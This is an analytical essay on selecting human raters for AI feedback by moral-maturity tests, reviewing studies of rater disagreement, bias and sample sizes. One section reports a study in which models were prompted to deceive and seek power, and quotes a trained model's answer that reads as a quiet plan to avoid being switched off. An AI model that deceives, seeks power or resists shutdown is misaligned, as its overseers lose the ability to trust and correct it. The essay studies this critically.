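A more basic problem is that a test can measure a preference accurately in every group without showing that the preference is a good one. A questionnaire about how much people value tradition compared with personal freedom might pass every invariance test across Republicans and Democrats, and rank people correctly from the most traditional to the most freedom-loving. We still couldn't tell from statistics alone which end of the scale was wiser. Edwards (1985) similarly separates the scientific question of whether researchers can compare moral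 values across cultures from the philosophical questions that follow if they can.

Rest and colleagues openly say that higher is better in a philosophical sense. They defend postconventional reasoning because, they argue, it relies on ideals people can share, is open to criticism and is meant not to favour some people at others' expense. These are attractive qualities in an overseer. But a devout rater might reply that some duties hold whether or not other people find the reasons convincing. More data about the test wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is a moral one.

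The definition of the highest stages has changed too. Rest's group loosened it after philosophers criticised Kohlberg's reliance on Rawls as too partisan. The change was probably an improvement, but the group made it through ethical reasoning, and other thoughtful people might have defined those stages differently.

An AI company can avoid this problem when a task has right answers. If high scorers catch dangerous medical advice more often, the company can prefer them for that reason, without judging whether their moral outlook is better. It can't do this for contested moral and political questions, which have no agreed answers to check against. Preferring high scorers there would give more influence to people who hold one view of ethics.

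### What a gap would do to a pool of raters

Small differences between groups can have large effects on who gets hired. Suppose 500 people from Group A and 500 from Group B apply to be raters, and Group B's scores average 0.5 standard deviations lower. This gap isn't an estimate for any real group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that admits 20% of Group A admits only 9% of Group B, so the company would hire 100 people from Group A and 45 from Group B.

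Stricter cut-offs make the imbalance worse:

| Share of Group A admitted | Share of Group B admitted | Group B's share of those hired |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 20% | 9% | 31% |
| 10% | 4% | 27% |
| 5% | 2% | 24% |

The sex difference on the DIT would have a smaller effect. If sex accounts for 0.5% of the variation in scores, and the pool contains equal numbers of women and men, women score about 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. A cut-off that admitted 20% of women would admit about 16% of men.

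Weighting everyone by score would do less harm to Group B than a cut-off. Suppose the company hires all 1,000 people, and the average P score is 45 in Group A and 39 in Group B, a gap of half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 12. Group B would have 46% of the total influence, compared with 31% of the jobs under the 20% cut-off.

Even if Group B's lower scores reflected a real difference in maturity, as a company might argue in defense of the cut-off, the difference in their work could be tiny. With a predictive validity of 0.20 in both groups, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations in scores corresponds to only 0.1 standard deviations in performance. In the earlier example of raters who each see 100 dangerous answers, Group B would catch one fewer on average than Group A. If the company could hire people directly for the number they catch, a standard that admitted 20% of Group A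 would admit about 17% of Group B. Using the maturity test instead would cut Group B's chances roughly in half, which could also cause the company legal trouble.

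## Has anyone tested developmental stages in AI training or feedback?

A company could defend those costs more easily with evidence that people at higher stages give AI better feedback. The most direct attempt to build on that idea is Vertical Moral Growth, a training method by Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University and the company Kaname Project. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Endo (2026) asserts that feedback quality varies systematically with the moral stage of the person giving it. Endo argues that averaging everyone's preferences dilutes principled positions with less developed ones, so developers should use feedback only from people at the highest stage.

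That policy would exclude almost all human raters, because Stage 6 is rare. Endo (2025), in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, estimated that fewer than 1% of adults have the outlook AI should learn. At that rate, fewer than 300 of Mercor's 30,000 contractors would qualify. To avoid this shortage, Endo had a language model write the Stage 6 feedback.

### How Vertical Moral Growth works

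Endo's method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese, on subjects from environmental justice to the governance of AI. An expert in adult development checked them.
2. The model that Endo wanted to train answered each dilemma in its own way.
3. The model then graded its answer against a description of Kohlberg's six stages. These grades played no part in the training.
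4. GPT-4o produced a Stage 6 version of each answer, appealing to principles such as justice and human dignity, and experts checked the results.

Endo first trained each model to imitate the 50 Stage 6 answers, then used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the Stage 6 answers to its own original ones. In this method, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

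Two experts then scored the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. Endo also gave the models 40 prompts that assigned them a persona with permission to deceive people and asked for things like a plan to "eliminate human interference". Two reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if it went along with the request, and as non-deceptive if it refused or proposed something ethical instead. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model.

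| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 45% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 40% | 50% |

Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 also learned to write at close to Stage 6, averaging 5.6 and 5.8. But after training, the larger one still gave deceptive answers to 87.5% of the prompts and the smaller one to 75%.

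The improvement in Japanese is far too large to be chance. The English result is less certain. The statistical test Endo used for the Japanese and Qwen results gives a p-value of about 0.06 for English, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if the training had no effect. The rise for Qwen3-32B, from 9 deceptive answers to 15, could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

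Endo thinks the Qwen models learned to use ethical language to justify bad plans. When a prompt asked for a way to maximise power and influence, Qwen3-32B began with universal principles and respect for all life, then proposed to promote the ethical use of AI. That may be a cover for seeking power, but a harmless reply might look roughly the same. Nobody checked how often the two reviewers agreed about which answers were deceptive.

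The difference between models may also have a technical cause. Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which probably adjusted the whole model, but trained Llama and Qwen with a method that adds a small set of new weights. *Vertical Moral Growth*, a shorter version of the work, described the larger Llama model as suffering "catastrophic forgetting", meaning that it lost earlier abilities. In the 2026 paper, Endo says instead that the Llama models resisted the change. The shorter version was a paper for the Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment at the machine learning conference ICML, and the workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025) invited work still in progress. Endo calls the later findings preliminary too.

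Even the good result for GPT-4o doesn't show that Stage 6 reasoning caused the improvement, because Endo compared each trained model only with the same model before training. A version trained on 50 careful Stage 4 answers might have refused to deceive just as often, on the grounds that deception breaks the law or betrays a duty.

Endo also didn't measure, select or compare any human raters, which is a bigger gap for a company choosing overseers. Endo prompted GPT-4o to write the Stage 6 answers, and so assumed that feedback improves with the giver's stage without testing it. To test it, researchers would have to ask people at different measured stages to judge the same answers, train a separate copy of the same model on each group's judgments, and see which copy behaved better.

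### Principled language and bad conduct

The Llama results are a problem for judging people by the stage of their language. The smaller model scored 5.8 out of 6 but still complied with 30 of the 40 requests.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found high-stage language in models that had received no special moral training of this kind. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other AI models score more than 600 answers. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the answers. The researchers put the typical figure for people at about 20%. Answers with denser meaning and more complex sentences tended to score higher. Some models used Stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. The researchers concluded that the stage assigned to a model's text is not a reliable sign of real moral reasoning.

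The mismatch between arguments and choices is weaker evidence than it sounds because Kohlberg's stages apply to reasons, not choices. Endo's prompts are a better test of conduct because hardly anyone would defend the plans requested. But they also show only what a model writes when its instructions permit deception.

A language model can pick up a style from 50 examples, whereas people gained at most half a stage when researchers asked for their most mature answers. In people, moral reasoning is also weakly related to behavior. Human scores may therefore still be informative, even though these experiments show that a text can have the features a scorer looks for when its author behaves badly, and that the scorer can't tell this from the text.

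Another risk in RLHF is that raters chosen because they value principled arguments might reward a model for merely sounding principled. An example in Endo's 2025 paper shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is doing only that. Given a prompt saying that its continued existence required an end to human interference, the trained model promised openness and cooperation, but also wrote that it would try to ensure "my existence is perceived as natural and indispensable". Endo presents this as a cooperative answer, but it could equally be a politer plan for making sure that nobody switches the model off.

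### Proposals to learn from wise people

Other writers also want AI to learn from unusually wise people, but would choose them without a test. In *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong favours training several models, each to imitate a different person whom an AI lab considers wise. Leong argues that ordinary feedback from many raters would probably merge their views into something inconsistent, while separate models would keep each person's outlook intact and could debate one another.

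One objection is that the lab's choice of people would be subjective. Leong replies that ordinary rating is also subjective, only less visibly, and that different projects could choose different people. This is a fair point about openness, but it doesn't show how a lab could check whether it has chosen well.

*Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI*, an essay by a Zen practitioner, is more doubtful about measurement. In Zen, a teacher watches a student for years before vouching for the student's wisdom. The essay suggests that this close observation protects against people learning to produce the signs of wisdom without becoming wise. Learning the signs without the wisdom is a serious problem for any maturity test. But an AI company can't watch thousands of contractors for years, and teachers make mistakes too.

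Some proposals concern people who use AI rather than people who oversee it. Xiao and colleagues mention Aruleswaran's suggestion that users need to reach a certain developmental stage before they can engage with AI safely, but they distance themselves from it.

### Has anyone tested the raters?

A limited search of research preprints and the wider web, up to December 2026, found no study that tested raters' developmental stage or wisdom and related their scores to their labels. The search didn't cover news reports or PubMed, the main index of medical research, and companies may have unpublished results. Researchers have given such tests to language models, as in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, and Xiao and colleagues gave their sentence-completion test to volunteers, but neither project related raters' scores to their labels.

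The closest study is *K-HATERS* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which gave people labelling Korean hate speech a short test of whether they resist tempting wrong answers. Among other projects, *MFTCXplain* (2025) recorded raters' personality and moral values, *That is Unacceptable* (2025) grouped raters by their moral values, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked raters about their attitudes to AI, but none of these studies measured maturity.

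### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly ordinary experiment. They would recruit raters without regard to maturity, because filtering people first would narrow the range of scores and hide any relationship between maturity and rating performance. Before rating anything, the raters would take at least two maturity tests under supervision, such as the DIT-2 and the WUSCT. One test isn't enough, because the DIT-2 and the identity essay correlated only weakly among medical students in Illinois. The raters would also take tests of verbal ability and knowledge of the relevant field, and report their education. The people scoring the maturity tests wouldn't know how anyone had performed as a rater.

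Each rater would then judge perhaps 200 chatbot answers, half of them containing a flaw that specialists had agreed on beforehand. The study should count false alarms as well as flaws caught, since a rater who rejects every answer will catch every flaw.

Questions used to score raters need defensible answers, which rules out many moral dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three raters agreed only modestly on which action was better in 100 dilemmas (kappa of 0.32 to 0.36), but almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described (0.92). Researchers can score raters on questions about benefit because there is an agreed answer to compare theirs with.

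Some of the flawed answers should sound principled, like the earlier argument for a double dose of painkillers, and some of the correct ones should be blunt. Kasat and colleagues suggest a similar method for testing models. If high scorers accepted the principled-sounding errors more often than other raters did, a company would have a good reason not to select them.

Raters should judge about 20 items twice, some days apart, to show whether they agree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency would also weaken any measured correlation between maturity and performance. If noise made up half the variation in performance scores, a correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.14.

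### How many raters would it take?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive if it doesn't. For a correlation of r, the number of raters they need is approximately:

raters needed = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% risk) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). A correlation of 0.20 gives a z of about 0.203, so the study needs about 194 raters. With the noisy performance scores just described, it would need about 390.

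But a correlation of 0.20 wouldn't show that the maturity test adds anything to an ability test. Suppose, as in the earlier hiring example, that ability correlates at 0.40 with performance and at 0.30 with maturity. Maturity would then correlate with performance at 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 even if it contributed nothing, because mature people tend to score higher on ability. Only the remaining 0.08 would be evidence for maturity itself. Adjusting for the variation that ability explains turns this into a partial correlation of about 0.09. Detecting a correlation that small takes a very large sample.

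| What the study has to detect | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.30 | 85 |
| Correlation of 0.20 | 194 |
| Correlation of 0.10 | 783 |
| What is left of a 0.20 correlation after controlling for ability | About 940 |

Controlling for education and domain knowledge as well would probably shrink the remainder further. If maturity explained an extra 4% of the variation in performance, a smaller study of about 165 raters would be enough. But in this example, maturity's unadjusted correlation with performance would then have to be about 0.31, which is higher than the usual correlation between moral reasoning and conduct.

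Covering several cultures would require even more raters. Researchers would need 194 in each country to look for a correlation of 0.20 there. To find out whether the test works in the Philippines but not in the United States, they would have to compare the two correlations directly. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.20 from one of zero would take about 385 raters per country, before adding any controls. Specialists from each country should also help choose the flawed answers, or raters might be marked down for not sharing an American idea of good advice.

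None of this is expensive by the industry's standards. If the tests and the 200 answers took a working day, paying 940 raters Mercor's average of a little over $130 would cost about $125,000, roughly 3% of what Mercor pays its contractors every day. Specialists, translators and trained scorers would cost extra.

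## When raters disagree about AI outputs, is someone wrong?

A study like that can score raters because specialists have agreed in advance which answers are flawed. Ordinary rating work has no agreed answers, and people disagree a lot. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 Americans to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and discarded 19 raters for poor work. Of the 36,400 verdicts from the other 104, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

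In-house safety experts also judged the conversations, and they disagreed with most raters in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts found the reply unsafe and the majority found it safe, while in 4% the reverse was true. If raters with high maturity scores sided with the experts more often, a company might conclude that the test had identified better judges. That would be right if the other raters had missed something, but wrong if they had understood the conversations equally well and simply had a different view of what a chatbot may say.

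### Why raters disagree

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with. Some of the 19 discarded raters had worked suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. Replacing them with attentive people reduces disagreement and loses nothing. But Aroyo and colleagues found them by checking their timings and answers, which takes much less effort than a maturity test.

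Other raters pay attention but lack knowledge. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of AI-generated images, including some for the prompt "muslim drinking". A rater who doesn't know that Islam forbids alcohol may see nothing to object to. Raters could choose "Unsure" if they lacked the background to judge. A company could avoid such mistakes by choosing raters who know the relevant culture, but a high maturity score doesn't show that a rater has this knowledge.

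The instructions can also be at fault. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, worked out simple rules that reproduced each DICES rater's labels and compared them with rules that reproduced the experts' labels. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user. The experts considered these replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle the matter. Adding a sentence to the instructions would be simpler than hiring only people who read them as the company's experts do, and it would make the company's decision visible.

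Some people have no stable opinion. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. A few people rated an identical exchange more than once, and Ghafouri and colleagues looked at how their scores changed. One person said "Hello", got a friendly greeting back, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The first person probably had no opinion about the greeting. The second may have seen the reply as balanced one time and evasive the next.

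Choosing different raters would only partly resolve the disagreement, because individual raters are often inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Finally, people have different values. Some of Kirk's participants wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot that would argue with them, and others wanted a neutral one. Both groups may have read the replies carefully, understood the task and still held their own views a week later. A company that chose raters to remove this disagreement would have to leave out one side.

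These causes can overlap. The DICES raters who disliked a change of subject may have had no clear instruction for that case and relied on their conviction that you shouldn't let a hateful remark pass. Oesterling and colleagues accept that ambiguity is often hard to separate from differences in values, since clarifying a rule usually means deciding whose values it should follow.

### How much does a rater's background matter?

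Rastogi and colleagues designed their dataset, DIVE, to compare groups. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, such as young Black women and older Latino men. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images and rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it.

The average differences were small. In ratings of personal harm, a woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black compared with white raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps between women and men and between Black and white raters narrowed when people judged how harmful others would find the images.

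Small average differences can still determine what happens to particular images. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, a size companies might use, and compared panels from one group with panels from everyone else. Of the 450 images about bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about one in eighteen) that the other panels would probably have passed.

Raters with training in safety policy also passed many images about bias that the diverse raters found harmful. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the trained raters had a blind spot. This is plausible, because recognising an ethnic stereotype often takes cultural knowledge, but it holds only if the diverse raters were right. The researchers also didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether training or background caused the difference. They chose images that had divided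 earlier raters, so disagreement is probably less common in everyday work.

The researchers measured how distinct each group's outlook was by dividing the agreement within the group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women as a whole but about 1.4 for young Black raters. A company that only balanced the numbers of men and women could therefore miss a viewpoint that a smaller group shares.

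Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of 21 models changed with the location of the raters, who were born in 75 countries. One model fell seven places when only ratings from people in Asia were used, and another rose seven places with only ratings from people in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

The researchers then simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel choosing one model for everybody. All-white panels appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but they left non-white people worse off. A company that selected raters by maturity could likewise raise the average score while leaving a minority worse off, and the average would not show that loss. No choice would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was a participant's favourite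 only 45% of the time when it was among the four or so on offer.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) combined evidence from eight datasets, including DIVE and PRISM. Age, gender and, where known, ethnicity together explained on average about 5% of the variation between raters. A rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history, also explained about 5%. Yet about 10% of the items were likely to pass as safe if too few raters came from a culture that considered them unsafe. A company can predict little about how someone will rate from their country, but leaving out a whole culture can still create a consistent gap in its ratings.

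### Moral values and rating habits

Ratings of offensiveness vary much more between individuals than between countries. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, who each rated about 35 social media comments on a five-point scale. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for wider region.

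Two of the six values in the questionnaire helped explain why regions differed. Care is concern about hurting people physically or emotionally, and Purity is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. Someone who scored one point above their country's average for Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

These effects are real but small. The 39.5% reflects differences in values, but also how freely people use the top of a scale and any other habit that makes a person's ratings higher or lower overall. Davani and colleagues gave half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the differences between regions but did not remove them. Some of the regional disagreement therefore came from an unclear question, but probably not all of it.

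*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined four datasets of ratings of hateful or offensive comments. In two of them, no characteristic of the raters had a reliable effect by itself. Ratings often depended on the combination of rater and comment. In one dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

Maurer and colleagues split the raters in Davani's data, one of the four datasets, in half, with a similar mix of people in each group. Care was the only characteristic that predicted ratings by itself in both groups. About half of all the effects they found appeared in only one group, so a company that replaced its raters with demographically similar people could still get somewhat different results.

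In the last dataset, the strongest predictors were whether people were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought someone should remove it. This is unsurprising, since wanting to remove a comment is nearly the same judgment as calling it toxic. Saakyan and colleagues cite more useful research, by Jiang and by Orlikowski and their colleagues in 2025, which found that individual rating behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographic groups did. A company could learn a rater's habits from their past work without asking about their religion or giving them a personality test.

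Demographic balance doesn't guarantee a balance of values either. In *That is Unacceptable*, 57 students, activists and researchers judged comments about celebrity scandals, and the raters' moral values weren't significantly related to their age or gender. With so few people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one.

The same raters agreed moderately well on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity (0.50 after correction for chance), but much less on whether it was acceptable (0.22).

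### Who goes when a company drops inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of dropping inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to an AI were. Dropping these raters looks like a neutral way to clean up data, since someone who contradicts themselves must be wrong at least once.

Some raters were responding to wording. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version.

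To measure inconsistency across the whole dataset, the researchers used the following steps:

1. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each rater and theme with at least five requests, they calculated the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread.
3. They repeatedly drew the same number of requests at random from everything that person had rated, and calculated the average variance of those scores.
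4. They divided the first variance by the second.

Suppose someone's scores for privacy requests have a variance of 225, while random sets of their scores have an average variance of 900. The ratio is 0.25, so this rater treats privacy requests much more alike than unrelated ones. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference.

Raters with high ratios gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half that gap, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full gap as the shift that filtering would cause.

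The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each request was harmful. They emphasize that filtering reversed 18.6% of verdicts, but their detailed results list 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote and 11 when only the less consistent half could. Some verdicts might therefore change whichever half a company kept. Comparing these results with those from randomly chosen halves would show how much of the change comes from consistency.

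The measure has a more basic problem, because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. A privacy theme could include deleting your own account and finding a stranger's home address. A discerning rater who scored the first request at 5 and the second at 95 would look inconsistent, while a rater who scored every privacy request at 80 would look consistent. The rater who always chose 80 would also have a higher average, which may partly explain why "consistent" raters seem stricter.

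Dropping raters with high ratios would therefore make a company's data stricter, whether or not those raters had judged badly. A model trained on that data might refuse dangerous requests more often, but it might also refuse more harmless requests from security researchers or worried parents. A company may prefer that trade-off, but it is a choice about values, and the company should not present it as data cleaning. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

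They also tried to use age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures to predict who would be inconsistent, but these explained almost nothing. To be useful here, a maturity test would have to predict inconsistency better than all of them.

### Noise to remove or information to keep?

According to Xu and Jurgens, early methods for handling disagreement assumed that every item has one true label and that raters who depart from it have made errors. On this view, a company should find the reliable raters and discount the rest. This works well for questions like whether a web link is broken. It also works for the rater who gave the same greeting both 10 and 100, because someone who answers at random has no perspective to preserve.

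Researchers who want to keep disagreement in the data reply that many questions have more than one reasonable answer. Oesterling and colleagues found that college-educated raters tended to label a chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, while less educated raters accepted it. The first group may have worried about chatbots giving medical advice, and the second may have thought tea was harmless. A single majority label would hide their disagreement. Because DIT scores rise with education, selecting high scorers would probably favor raters who objected to the tea.

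Both sides are right about different kinds of disagreement. Asking people to rate some items twice helps distinguish these kinds, because a person with a firm conviction will usually repeat a judgment and a careless one often won't. But consistency doesn't prove that a person understood the task. The DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot might do so every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency.

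A maturity test could remove both kinds of disagreement. The DIT's safeguards reject people who answer at random, and people who rush through a test may well rush through their work. But the test also gives less credit to some religious reasons. Suppose 100 people rate an image that mocks a religious figure. Ten answer at random, and five of those call it harmful. Twenty devout raters all call it harmful, and the other 70 call it harmless.

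An attention check removes the ten random raters. A maturity cut-off removes eight of them, but also 12 of the devout raters and 20 of the others. The rejection rates are invented, but they show how a company could be misled:

| Who remains | Number of raters | Share who call the image harmful | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 25% | 62% |
| Those who pass the attention check | 90 | 22% | 65% |
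| Those who pass the maturity cut-off | 60 | 15% | 74% |

The maturity test would look far better than the other method if the company judged them by agreement, but nearly all of that advantage comes from rejecting devout raters more often than other raters. If the cut-off had rejected both groups at the same rate, agreement would have risen only to about 64%. Most raters in every row call the image harmless, but a reward model trained on the share who object would get a weaker signal that some people find it offensive.

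The average effect on ratings might be much smaller than in this example. If a maturity test lowered the average Purity score of a company's raters by one point, Davani's results suggest the raters would score comments only about 0.05 points less offensive on a five-point scale. But an average across thousands of ordinary comments could hide a much larger change on the few that concern religion or sex.

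Before adopting a cut-off, a company could have everyone rate the same items, including some repeats, and then look at the ratings from people it would have rejected. If they contradict themselves and agree with one another no better than chance, the test is mostly catching careless work. If they are consistent and agree with one another more than with the people who passed, as young Black raters did in DIVE, their disagreement with the others has a common cause. It might be a misreading of the instructions, which the company can check by clarifying them and asking again. If the disagreement remains and nobody has missed a relevant fact, the test is probably filtering out a moral view.

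## Which human qualities predict better labelling, red-teaming and supervision?

A company that wants better judgments without excluding people for their moral views could look for qualities more directly related to the work, such as knowledge of the subject or a record of catching errors.

### What experts notice

Experts sometimes see things that lay raters miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post once as a close friend, once as a therapist and once with no assigned role. They then looked for replies that agreed with the user's view of what caused a problem or who was to blame, which they call endorsement. Agreeing that a user's sister is selfish would be endorsement, but saying that the user's anger at her is understandable would only be soothing.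 Replies written as a friend contained more endorsement than those written as a therapist.

Two people from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults without such training rated some of the replies. Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of these (60%). With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and the trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, so training a reward model on their helpfulness ratings would have done little to make it favour either style.

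Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar gap between experts and crowdworkers. Three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Across 21 questions, the typical agreement between two experts was 0.58, compared with 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote that we all wish things were different, the experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings, but one crowdworker thought it validated them. The crowdworkers in one dataset had received an hour of training and still fell short of the experts.

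Some of the people seeking support had reported how understood or cared for a reply made them feel. However, on six questions, the crowdworkers' ratings matched these reports better than the experts' did (0.33 compared with 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both have been too polite, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. Even so, the person who received a reply is the best judge of whether it made them feel understood, while a clinician is a better judge of whether that feeling will do them any good. A company has to decide which of these it wants to know before it can say who is the better rater.

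Experts can write down their criteria, but other people may not be able to apply them. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), people without the relevant background checked images against criteria that drew on community knowledge. One criterion was that a Kasavu saree, a traditional garment from Kerala, India, must not have heavy embellishment. Two raters agreed on this for only 58% of the images because neither knew how much embellishment was too much. The marking schemes that companies now pay professionals to write could have the same problem.

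### How much do experts agree?

Experts agree more about whether something is correct than about how significant it is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists who assessed the same peer-review comment agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Agreement on significance was harder because that question had three possible answers instead of two, but the gap was still large after correction for chance (0.82 and 0.44). In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marking AI answers as correct or incorrect agreed 84% of the time.

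Agreement was far worse when three psychiatrists rated AI replies to people with mental health problems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the psychiatrists scored 360 replies on eight factors, using the same instructions. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

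Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews with them revealed three outlooks: putting safety first, emphasising keeping the person engaged, and paying particular attention to culture. A study of three people can't show how common these outlooks are among psychiatrists, but it does show that a company that hires only fully qualified specialists may still have to choose between clinical philosophies. More preparation may not help much. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians who judged chatbot conversations with teenagers held two sessions to align their standards and still found it hard to agree on how to balance approaches to safety.

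On some of these tasks, AI models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a model grading medical chatbot answers matched individual physicians slightly better than other physicians did (0.698 compared with 0.672). *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for 27 clinicians rating worrying behaviour by chatbots. This doesn't make the models better judges than the experts, because a model that always gives the most common opinion will agree with most people fairly often, even when that opinion is wrong.

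### Does it matter which expert a company hires?

The best data on this question come from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that OpenAI uses to test AI. Physicians decided whether each chatbot answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, physicians disagreed about whether the same answer met the criterion.

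Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 15.8% of the variation in verdicts to the criterion, only 2.4% to the physician, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case. When they removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

The 2.4% only measures how much physicians differ in leniency, so it doesn't show that they are equally good. Suppose one physician wrongly passes ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones, while a second makes no mistakes. Both pass the same number of answers, so this analysis would find no difference between them. Differences in skill from case to case would be part of the 81.8%, along with differences of opinion and inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate these.

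The results suggest that a company should check its conversations for unclear descriptions before replacing its physician graders. Other physicians had marked some conversations as ambiguously worded or lacking important information. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of those, compared with 13.2% of conversations where nothing was unclear. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed only 13.4% of the time. However, this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling in the missing details would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

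Seniority may matter less than a company would expect when the criteria are detailed. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared 90 physicians, mostly still in training, with 45 who were nearly all fully qualified specialists. The two groups agreed substantially in their decisions on 82,500 points, though more on some points than on others.

### Do better-informed lay raters do better?

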